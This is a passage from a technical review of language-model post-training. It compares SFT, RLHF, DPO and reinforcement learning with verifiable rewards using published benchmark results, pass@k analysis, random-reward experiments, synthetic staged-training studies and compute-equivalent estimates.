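The exact solution also shows that the best model under this objective is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward. Suppose the starting model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90% of the time, with rewards of 1 and 0. The best model gives the good answer 45% of the time when β is 0.5 and 86% of the time when β is 0.25. An answer that the starting model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high compared with β.

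### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. Both comparisons measure the combined effect of SFT and RLHF. Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model about 73% of the time over a model of the same size with SFT alone, so RLHF probably added a good deal beyond SFT. Contractors who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. Training the largest InstructGPT model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, compared with 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3.

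But RLHF also lowered some benchmark scores, an example of the alignment tax. To reduce it, Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective:

γ × log π(text)

averaged over samples of pretraining text. While the model learns to earn a high reward, it also keeps practicing ordinary next-token prediction, and γ sets how much that practice counts. The table shows scores for the models with 175 billion parameters when the prompt contained solved examples. DROP asks questions about a passage that often require arithmetic, and RTE asks whether a conclusion follows from a passage.

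| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF | RLHF with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag, accuracy | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0, F1 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, F1 | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, BLEU | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| RTE, accuracy | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

The pretraining updates reversed most of the losses and hardly changed how much contractors liked the answers, but they doubled the training time. Strengthening the penalty for drift did not work as well. In tests with the smallest model, even a penalty coefficient (β) 100 times the default did not restore the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it greatly reduced the reward.

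The last two columns make the cleanest comparison. The RLHF runs started from a slightly different fine-tuned model than the one in the SFT column. That starting model was trained with fewer passes over the example answers and with some pretraining text mixed in.

Some of the drop in benchmark scores may come from answer format rather than lost ability. Without solved examples in the prompt, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 after SFT alone, and the pretraining updates did not bring it back up. With examples, SFT did not lower the score. If SFT had destroyed the ability, a few examples would be unlikely to restore it.

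### GPT-4's exam scores

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compares the base model with the post-trained one on the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including university admission tests, medical questions and sommelier exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%.

The test was fair to the base model. The prompt included solved questions with explanations, which showed the model what kind of answer to give, and the model wrote its own explanation before answering. OpenAI left out essay questions because the model trained to follow instructions would have had an advantage on them for reasons other than knowledge.

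Scores rose on 13 exams and fell on 15, and some changed much more than the average. AP Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and AP Microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. But these changes amount to eight questions out of 60 and four out of 30, so much of the variation may be chance. The near-zero average change is consistent with post-training having little effect on knowledge of school and professional subjects.

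Post-training did harm GPT-4's calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a sample of MMLU questions, the probabilities the base model gave its answers were close to how often it was right, while the post-trained model's were much further off. This makes the model's confidence a less reliable guide to when to trust it, which the exam average does not measure.

These results are from 2023, before developers added long reinforcement learning runs on mathematics and code, so they do not show that post-training today leaves exam scores unchanged.

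### New kinds of request and less varied answers

A model can do well on requests like those in its training data and badly on others. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared three ways of using the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA:

- SFT alone.
- SFT followed by RLHF.
- Best-of-16, which samples 16 answers from the SFT model and returns the one that the reward model scores highest.

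The summarization models were trained on Reddit posts and tested on Reddit posts and news articles. The instruction-following tests used existing models and three sets of requests, the hardest of which asked for several steps in a row. GPT-4 judged the answers.

RLHF beat SFT on every set, but not always because it generalized better. All three methods lost about the same amount of quality when moved from Reddit posts to news articles, while on the multi-step requests RLHF lost much less than SFT. The instruction-following results may also partly reflect length, because the RLHF models tended to write longer answers and judges tend to favor those.

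Best-of-16 also beat SFT in every comparison, and on summarization it beat RLHF. It can only return answers that the SFT model produces, so a better answer was usually among the SFT model's 16 attempts. Much of RLHF's gain on these tasks could therefore come from making good answers more frequent.

However, RLHF reduced the variety of the model's summaries. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts and measured how much they differed in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted one another. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning, while the contradiction measure hardly changed. Summaries of different posts also became somewhat more alike. Best-of-16 did not make summaries of different posts more alike in wording or meaning, so the reward model alone cannot explain that effect. Raising β reduced both variety and quality,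 even though a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point.

Part of the loss of diversity may be avoidable. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a reward for novelty and reports 17% more varied output than standard RLHF for a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, but only 6% more for one with 7 billion. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* measured each step of a controlled pipeline and found that SFT also affects diversity, though not the same kinds as reward-based training.

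SFT's weaker generalization may depend on its data. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), SFT matched or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks once the training prompts were varied and the answers included reasoning. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, SFT generalizes when the training examples cover the needed solution methods well. Both papers concern reinforcement learning in general, not training on human preferences, but they suggest that better SFT data might have narrowed the gap Kirk's group found.

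### Stage by stage in open models

Open recipes let readers follow a single model through its training. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) started from Tülu 2, an instruction-tuned version of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. They then trained it in two alternative ways on the same preference data, shown in the DPO and PPO rows of the table.

| Stage | Knowledge | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Instruction-following |
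|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 52.0 | 37.0 | 30.7 | 32.7 | not reported |
| SFT | 55.4 | 47.8 | 45.1 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| SFT, then DPO | 55.3 | 50.9 | 45.9 | 69.3 | 52.8 |
| SFT, then PPO | 56.0 | 52.0 | 47.7 | 71.5 | 54.4 |

SFT brought most of the gain in reasoning (the average of GSM8K and BBH) and in coding. Preference training improved truthfulness and instruction-following much more than anything else, and it left knowledge (the MMLU score) almost unchanged.

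That held across different preference datasets. Ivison and colleagues ran DPO on 14 of them, and the resulting models all scored within about a point of one another on knowledge. Their averages across all categories varied more, from 51.5 to 61.0, compared with 56.8 for SFT alone, so the wrong preferences can make a model worse overall. The clearest case was the newer of two sets of Chatbot Arena votes, which cut the safety score from 91.8 to 58.1, apparently because the volunteers often preferred more toxic answers.

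The best dataset, UltraFeedback, was synthetic. Its score for each answer is the average of separate ratings for qualities such as helpfulness, which worked better than a single overall rating. HelpSteer, with about 9,000 examples that people rated in the same way, did about as well as a human-rated set 17 times as large.

The algorithm mattered less than the data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced DPO, reports that the method matches or beats PPO-based methods. In the later comparison, PPO beat DPO on all five datasets tried, but by only 0.7 points on average. Nearly all of its 2.3-point average lead in safety comes from the Chatbot Arena votes, where PPO lowered the safety score less than DPO did, and most of its 1.3-point average lead in reasoning comes from the Nectar dataset.

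A larger reward model helped mainly with mathematics. Replacing a 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same preferences raised the GSM8K score from 53 to 58 but increased the overall average by only 0.6 points.

Newer recipes add another stage after preference training. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that earlier open models did well in chat evaluations such as AlpacaEval but lagged in mathematics and in following checkable instructions. Its recipe adds reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after SFT and DPO, and Olmo 3 follows the same order.

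Scores measured right after the preference stage may miss benefits that appear only later. Ettinger and colleagues found that this stage lowered Olmo 3 Think's IFEval score but made the reinforcement learning that followed more effective.

### What further training makes a model forget

The alignment tax is one case of a more general problem, since any further training can damage abilities that it does not exercise. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CapTrack*, using seven models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama families with 4 to 80 billion parameters. They trained each model on a mixture of general data and either legal or medical data, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. They then compared each trained model with its original version on 28 general benchmarks.

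SFT lowered performance by an average of 12.7%, and DPO lowered it by less than 3%. The difference remained under matched training conditions, so the data does not seem to explain it. Running DPO after SFT recovered some of the lost performance. In the Llama models trained on legal data, the loss in instruction-following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

Factual tests miss much of the damage from training. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro and IFEval, but its performance in other languages fell by 16%. After DPO, Llama models refused unsafe requests 7% less often by the study's measure.

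The averages depend on what counts as forgetting. Thede and colleagues count changes in default behavior, such as shorter answers and fewer bullet points, which some users would welcome. They acknowledge that not every change is harmful. But SFT also caused Gemma to lose 11% on tests of knowledge and skills, mostly in mathematics and code, and this loss is hard to regard as a change of style.

All seven models were already instruction-tuned, so the study measures the effect of a second round. A company adapting a finished model can expect such losses, but a base model going through SFT for the first time may gain far more than it loses, as Llama 2 did. Using general instruction data instead of legal data did not consistently reduce the losses. Methods that limited how much the weights could change reduced the forgetting, but they also reduced what the models learned about law.

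These results seem to conflict with InstructGPT's, where RLHF without pretraining updates did more harm than SFT. But InstructGPT trained GPT-3 using PPO with a reward model, while these results come from using DPO on much newer models that had already undergone preference training. Neither result shows that one stage is always more harmful than the other.

### A more likable model or a more capable one

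On one reading, preference training changes how much people like a model's answers but not what the model can do. GPT-4's unchanged exam average supports this, as does the one-point spread in knowledge scores across 14 preference datasets. This reading would also mean that the contractors' preference for the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT over the large GPT-3, which has more than 100 times as many parameters, is weak evidence of ability. The smaller model had not caught up in knowledge, and its HellaSwag accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 79.1% for GPT-3.

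The other reading is that doing what someone meant to ask is itself a capability. If GPT-3 had only needed a hint about the expected form of answer, a good prompt should have closed the gap. Two InstructGPT researchers competed to write such a prompt, but contractors still preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 with the winning prompt 71% of the time. InstructGPT models also made fewer errors of a kind users would care about regardless of style. When a task required using only the information supplied, such as summarizing a text, they made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

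TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, shows how the two readings can mix. An evaluator can count an evasive answer as true, so the test has a second score for answers that are both true and informative. These are the results for the models with 175 billion parameters, using the standard prompt:

| Model | True | True and informative |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 28% | 25% |
| SFT | 52% | 27% |
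| RLHF | 76% | 75% |
| RLHF with pretraining updates | 71% | 69% |

SFT made the model more truthful almost entirely by making it less informative, while RLHF made it give true answers that said something. With a different prompt, which told the model to decline unless it was certain, 88% of the RLHF model's answers were true but only 38% were also informative. GPT-4 also improved greatly on TruthfulQA after RLHF, with no change in its exam average. The most natural explanation is that these models already had much of the relevant knowledge and that RLHF made them use it instead of repeating a popular error. (OpenAI did not check GPT-4's RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, so some of that gain could be contamination.)

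The first reading is therefore right about knowledge, and the second is right about how well a model handles an ordinary request. Mathematics and coding fall between the two. Preference training with PPO raised Tülu 2's reasoning score by 4.2 points and its coding score by 2.6, so it changed more than tone. But the PPO models were much more likely than the DPO models to write out their steps without being shown how, and that may account for much of their advantage in reasoning. If so, that part of the advantage would come from using an ability the model already had, not from gaining a new one.

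Evidence that preference training improves instruction-following is weaker on tests that don't use a judge. Tülu 2's 10-point gain with PPO is in the average of three tests, two of which are AlpacaEval win rates, which are higher for longer answers. On tests that mostly check more directly whether the model followed instructions, DPO recovered nearly all of the points that the Llama models had lost in SFT, but preference training lowered Olmo 3's score.

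## Staged experiments on what reinforcement learning adds to pretraining

Preference training seems to work largely by making a model use abilities it already has. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) has brought larger gains in mathematics and coding, but researchers disagree about whether it elicits what the model could already do sometimes or creates new abilities. An ordinary accuracy score rises in both cases, so researchers give the model many attempts at each problem and check whether any succeeds.

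### Counting many attempts

If a model solves a problem in a share p of its attempts, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A problem that the model solves in 2% of attempts has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@128 of about 92%, but if the model never solves a problem, pass@k is zero for any k.

Suppose a test has ten problems, and the base model solves each of six problems 20% of the time and never solves the other four. Its pass@1 is 12% and its pass@128 is 60%. If training raises its success rate on each of the six to 70%, pass@1 rises to 42% but pass@128 stays at 60%. If training instead lets the model solve one of the other four 5% of the time, pass@1 rises to 12.5% and pass@128 rises to 70%.

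To estimate pass@k, researchers sample n answers to a problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

When k is large, a model can also succeed by luck. The answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have about a 64% chance of getting it right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Luck is much less of a problem in programming, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

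### Base models given hundreds of attempts

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This algorithm samples several answers to each problem and gives answer i the score

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Training makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right one scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they have the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the problem.

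Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions further trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points with 128 attempts per problem. Coding and visual mathematics showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already been instruction-tuned.

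In their own runs, they trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 base model on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. The table shows its scores on 821 other Omni-MATH problems and on MATH-500:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
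| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Pass@1 nearly tripled on Omni-MATH, while pass@256 fell by 5 points, or about 43 problems. Reinforcement learning does not always narrow the range of problems a model can solve. With three of five other algorithms Yue and colleagues tried, pass@256 on Omni-MATH ended slightly above the base model's. The firmer result is that none of the algorithms raised pass@256 nearly as much as pass@1.

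On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19, all among those 23. To check for guesses, Yue and colleagues removed problems whose answers the model could guess, then read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest ones left. On five of the six problems where the verdict was clear, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once. The check is small, but the coding results also make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern.

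By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning and answers from DeepSeek R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every k. Supervised training can therefore extend what a model can solve if the examples contain something the model could not have produced itself.

Other researchers also report that reinforcement learning can do this. In *ProRL* (2025), models trained for longer solved problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, note that ProRL's success came on synthetic reasoning tasks, where base models are weak. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) continues the dispute, arguing that reinforcement learning with problems in a planned order can take reasoning beyond the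 base model.

### Random rewards

If RLVR mostly draws out existing abilities, the reward might not need to be accurate. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, tested this by replacing the usual reward with worse ones. In the most extreme version, every answer had a 50% chance of earning a reward, whatever it contained. The table shows how much Qwen 2.5 Math 7B gained on MATH-500:

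| What earned the reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common answer in 64 attempts before training | 27.1 |
| A particular incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Chance | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from them. With Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, random and incorrect rewards improved scores little or lowered them. Shao and colleagues conclude that pretraining at least partly explains these results.

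They point in particular to the model's habit of writing code. Before the training, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, even when the rewards were useless. But this habit cannot explain the whole gain, which was 21 points with random rewards. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, a rise from 65% to 90% would have added about 8 points, and writing code every time would have added less than 12.

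Part of the remainder may be the base model's recovery from a prompt format that lowered its starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the contrast between Qwen and Llama and found that Qwen's official chat format sharply reduced the base model's accuracy. The instruction-tuned version of the same Qwen model, already trained on that format, gained very little from RLVR.

Contamination is another possible explanation. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen 2.5 Math 7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems when given 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean test, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data, fit this explanation. Correct rewards had a clear advantage there, and the others changed the score by −0.4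 to +4.5 points.

A later version of *Spurious Rewards* proposes that clipping in GRPO could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do, even when rewards are random. GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one to limit how much a single update changes the model. If the upper limit is 1.2, a token with a probability of 10% reaches the limit at 12%, while one at 90% can rise to 100% without reaching it. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation and finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's answers are.

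*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides the clearest sign that earlier training matters. It trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pretraining and one after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. The outcomes differed, and since the answers and rewards were identical, the difference must come from what the two checkpoints had already learned.

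*Checking the Checkers* leaves open what causes the gains, because the experiments differ in their prompts, clipping and models. But all the proposed explanations depend on the state of the model before reinforcement learning. If researchers have tested a new reward method only on Qwen models and old mathematics problems, the gains may therefore come from Qwen.

### A definition based on what the base model can reach

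The dispute is partly about what "could already do" means. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so strictly speaking it could already produce any answer. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a practical test based on a model's "accessible support", which is what the model can produce within a limited budget of attempts, search and training. Post-training is elicitation when it makes behavior within the accessible support more reliable, and creation when it brings new behavior into that support.

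Under this definition, the name of the method does not settle the matter. SFT can create an ability if a stronger model or a search procedure supplied the examples. Reinforcement learning may only elicit one if a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. In that case, the best model is the starting model with its answers reweighted by reward, as in the derivation of DPO. For answers a and b, with rewards R, the ratio of their probabilities after training is

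q(a)/q(b) = [p₀(a)/p₀(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β)

where p₀ is the starting model's probability and β the strength of the penalty.

Reweighting can look like a sudden new ability. Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, gives the wrong one 100 times as often as the right one, and earns 1 more point for the right one. After training with β at 0.25, the model is right 35% of the time. At 0.2 it is right 60% of the time, and at 0.1 over 99%. The model sometimes gave the right answer before training, but anyone who looked only at its most common answer would have seen it change from wrong to right.

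Li and Liu acknowledge that the definition has limits. They give no single way to measure accessible support, which depends on the base model, the sampling method, the test and the budget. A problem that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a pass@128 of 12% and a pass@4,096 of 98%. If training made the model solve it every time, a researcher with a budget of 128 attempts would probably call that creation and one with 4,096 would call it elicitation, so claims about either need to state the budget.

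### Experiments that control every stage

Nobody knows exactly what problems were in the pretraining data of Qwen or Llama, so experiments on these models cannot show whether a problem was new to them. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this by training small models, with 100 million parameters, entirely on synthetic arithmetic problems. A program generated each problem as a network of quantities that depend on one another, then wrote it as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every step and the result were right, which rules out lucky guesses.

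They pretrained the model on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. They then ran reinforcement learning on 200,000 samples from one of four ranges of difficulty: 7 to 10, 9 to 12, 11 to 14, or 17 to 20 operations. The results depended on the test problems:

- On problems with 2 to 10 operations, like those in pretraining, pass@1 rose but pass@128 did not, whichever range the model had practiced on.
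- On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved occasionally, practice in that same range raised pass@128.
- On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved in 128 attempts, practice on 11 to 14 operations again raised pass@128.

The gains in pass@128 reached 42%. With a budget of 128 attempts, the improvement on the hardest problems counts as creation under Li and Liu's definition. It came from practice on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the edge of competence. GRPO's scoring helps explain why harder practice worked less well. If the model succeeds in 1% of attempts, a group of six attempts contains a success about 6% of the time. At one success in 10,000 attempts, that falls to 0.06%, so nearly every group contains only failures and the model learns nothing from it.

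Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that this resolves the dispute. They say pretraining covers ordinary mathematics and coding problems well, so reinforcement learning adds little beyond reliability, while synthetic tasks with little coverage leave room for new abilities. This is plausible for MATH-500, where Qwen's pass@256 was already 96%. It explains Omni-MATH less well, because the base model failed 31% of the problems in all 256 attempts, and training still did not enable it to solve them. The practice problems may not have been at the right level of difficulty, or the training runs may have been too short.

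Reinforcement learning also taught the model to solve harder problems in a new kind of story only if pretraining had included enough of that kind. In a second experiment, the pretraining data contained problems of every difficulty in one kind of story but only two-operation problems in another. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When the second kind made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model did not learn to solve harder problems in it. When it made up 1%, the model learned to solve even 20-operation problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60%. On the harder problems, many of its correct solutions had a structure unlike those it had seen in the first kind of story, so it was not only copying old solutions with new nouns.

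One percent of a 10-billion-token corpus is still 100 million tokens, and the model had learned nothing except this kind of arithmetic. The experiment did not measure how much exposure a large model needs to one skill among thousands.

### Mid-training or more reinforcement learning

The same researchers tested how to divide a fixed amount of computing between mid-training and reinforcement learning. Both stages used problems with 11 to 14 operations. To compare their costs, they converted reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of training tokens:

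T_RL ≈ (5/3) × N × r × L

Here N is the number of samples, r the number of attempts at each (six), and L the length of an attempt in tokens (2,048). The factor of 5/3 accounts for the extra compute each token takes in reinforcement learning, where the model has to generate its own text, compared with mid-training, where it does not.

On problems with 11 to 14 operations, spending all or most of the budget on mid-training worked best, and giving 20% to reinforcement learning produced the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, giving 80% to reinforcement learning worked best. Mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these hardest problems. Mid-training can show the model worked solutions it would rarely find by itself, so reinforcement learning then has more successes to reinforce.

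Making part of the reward depend on correct intermediate steps raised pass@1 on the hardest problems by another 4 to 5%. Such a reward is easy to set up for synthetic problems, where a program can check each step, but much harder for ordinary mathematics.

### Reasoning data left out of pretraining

If pretraining determines what later stages can achieve, a model that lacked reasoning examples in pretraining might never catch up. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025), in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, tested this at a more realistic scale. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each. One was trained only on a general corpus of web pages, mathematics and code. For the other three, questions with worked answers made up 20% of the tokens. The first of these models used a small set of 1.2 million carefully made examples, the second used a large and varied set of 336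 billion tokens, and the third used both.

All four models then went through SFT on the small set. Two of them, the model without reasoning data and the one with both sets, also went through reinforcement learning. Each column of the table uses a different group of tests, so scores are comparable only within a column:

| Reasoning data in pretraining | After pretraining | After SFT | After SFT and RLVR |
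|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7 | 29.9 | 37.9 |
| None, with twice as much SFT | 52.7 | 34.0 | not reported |
| Small set | 55.0 | 37.3 | not reported |
| Large set | 64.1 | 46.7 | not reported |
| Both sets | 64.1 | 51.0 | 56.7 |

Neither SFT nor reinforcement learning closed the gap. After reinforcement learning, the model with both sets averaged 39.6% on the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, and the one without reasoning data averaged 14.2%. (The paper compares doubled SFT with a score of 26.6 instead of 29.9, but 26.6 seems to be an average over several SFT datasets. Doubling the SFT therefore probably added about 4 points, not the 7 that the paper reports.)

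Akter and colleagues conclude that SFT cannot make up for missing reasoning data in pretraining, but their test compared unequal amounts of data. The models given reasoning data in pretraining were trained on about 200 billion tokens of it. Doubling the SFT added 4.8 million examples, which would total about 155 billion tokens if every example reached the limit of about 32,000, and the real total was probably far lower. The experiment therefore shows that twice the usual SFT is not enough, but not that the same amount of reasoning data helps more in pretraining than in SFT.

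The result also varies by subject. Compared with the model pretrained on the small set, the model with doubled SFT was 2.5 points behind in mathematics and slightly ahead in science. Most of its deficit came from code, where it scored 14.6 against 24.8. The model without reasoning data got worse at knowledge tests, with its average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro falling from 47.1 after pretraining to 38.9 at the end of training. The tests took different forms at the two stages, so some of the drop may come from answers that were too long or wrongly formatted.

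A later study separates timing from quantity more cleanly. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining*, trained an Olmo 3 model with 150 million parameters on general mathematical web pages, with worked solutions making up 20% of all tokens. They varied only how long the model trained on web pages before the solutions began. The table shows the loss on GSM8K solutions, where lower is better:

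| Share of training before solutions began | Share of solutions after that | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 1.744 |
| 20% | 25% | 1.754 |
| 40% | 33% | 1.771 |
| 60% | 50% | 1.853 |
| 80% | 100% | 2.411 |

Delaying the solutions never helped, but it did little harm until more than 40% of training had passed. The large loss in the last row may be due more to training only on solutions at the end than to the delay. The collection had only 277 million tokens, and in a related test, a model trained on it alone did far worse than one trained on web pages alone. The best share for the collection in that test was 20%, and 10% was almost as good.

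Reasoning examples also take up room that could go to plain facts. In a simplified model, Huang and colleagues derived how much weight training should give to single facts, as opposed to chains of reasoning that combine them:

best weight on facts = 1 / (2 − z + √(z² − z + 1)), where z = L × (1 − q)

When 30% of facts never appear in a chain, the best weight on facts is 54% for two-step chains and 60% for four-step chains. Longer chains need more weight on facts because they use more of the training budget, leaving less for covering the facts.

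Huang and colleagues did not fine-tune any of these models, so their results cannot show whether later training would have erased the differences. The evidence on that question comes mainly from Akter and colleagues' four models, with one pretraining run each.

### Pretraining scores that last through fine-tuning

Developers usually choose a corpus by testing base models, which makes sense only if the better base model is still better after fine-tuning. Fan and colleagues, whose nine data mixtures kept almost the same order on HellaSwag after SFT, found that this varied greatly across their 20 tests. The table shows some of the correlations between scores before and after SFT:

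| Test | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy: school science | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| BoolQ: yes-or-no questions | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| PIQA: everyday physical knowledge | 0.87 | 0.71 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | −0.34 | 0.53 |
| MultiRC: reading several sentences together | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| WiC: whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | −0.07 | −0.43 |

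The average correlation for the larger model was 0.59. With only nine mixtures, a correlation must exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, so many of these figures could be due to chance. A correlation can also be low because all nine models scored about the same on a test, so that their order depends on noise. The high correlations for everyday knowledge and science are more trustworthy, and they suggest that differences between corpora on such tests mostly remain after SFT.

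In Fan and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter base models, the share of code also had a correlation of −0.98 with the average score on everyday reasoning, although the correlation was positive for some tests in that group, including 0.51 for questions about social situations. After SFT, code share had a correlation of 0.73 with science scores.

These figures are weak evidence, because the mixtures contained only three different shares of code. Even if code had no effect, three points would give a correlation stronger than 0.9, positive or negative, about 29% of the time. As code rose from 25% to 45%, web pages also fell from 65% to 25% and reference texts rose from 10% to 30%, so the decline in everyday reasoning could just as well come from the drop in web pages.

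### Dividing the credit between stages

The synthetic experiments show why reinforcement learning can't be assigned a fixed share of a gain. In the test with two kinds of story, if we compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, the whole improvement on hard problems seems to come from that stage. But the same reinforcement learning did nothing for a model that had never seen the second kind of story in pretraining. If we compare the two finished models, the improvement seems to come from the 1% of pretraining data that contained the second kind. Both comparisons are correct, because the improvement required both the data and reinforcement learning, and whichever is added last seems to account for all of it.

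Something similar seems to happen with real models. Zhang, Neubig and Yue cite research in which Llama models, after mid-training on reasoning data, responded to reinforcement learning about as well as Qwen models. So part of the apparent success of a reinforcement learning recipe on Qwen probably came from Qwen's training data, and a gain measured on one base model may shrink or vanish on another.

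Testing only base models can also miss benefits of pretraining data that appear after SFT. In Akter and colleagues' experiment, adding the small set of careful examples to the large one made no difference to the average score after pretraining, but the model pretrained on both sets was 4 points ahead after SFT. Some of that lead may come from familiarity with the small set, since the SFT used it again.

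## Estimates of what training changes are worth in compute

Researchers measure the gains from data, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning in different units, such as test scores, loss or win rates. To compare these gains with one another and with those from scale, they convert each into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement.

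### Working out the gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure the value of a change by its compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with compute C reaches performance p without the change and p* with it, the gain is C′/C, where C′ is the estimated training compute needed to reach p* without the change.

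Estimating C′ requires knowing how fast scores rise with compute. If a score rises by s points for every tenfold increase, an improvement of g points is worth

C′/C = 10^(g/s)

If a new recipe adds 7.5 points and scores rise by 5 points per tenfold increase in compute, the recipe is worth about 32 times the compute (10^1.5). If scores instead rise by 10 points per tenfold increase, it is worth about 5.6 times the compute (10^0.75).

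The slope varies between tests, so one training change can have very different compute-equivalent gains. Meta's Llama models give a real example. Llama 3.3 70B is the same size as Llama 3.1 70B but has newer post-training. Llama 3.1 405B had about as many pretraining tokens as the 70-billion-parameter version, so it took about 5.8 times as much compute. The last column uses the slope between the two Llama 3.1 models to convert the effect of the newer post-training:

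| Test | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.0 | 86.0 | 88.6 | 1 (no gain) |
| MATH | 68.0 | 77.0 | 73.8 | about 15 |
| IFEval | 87.5 | 92.1 | 88.6 | about 1,500 |

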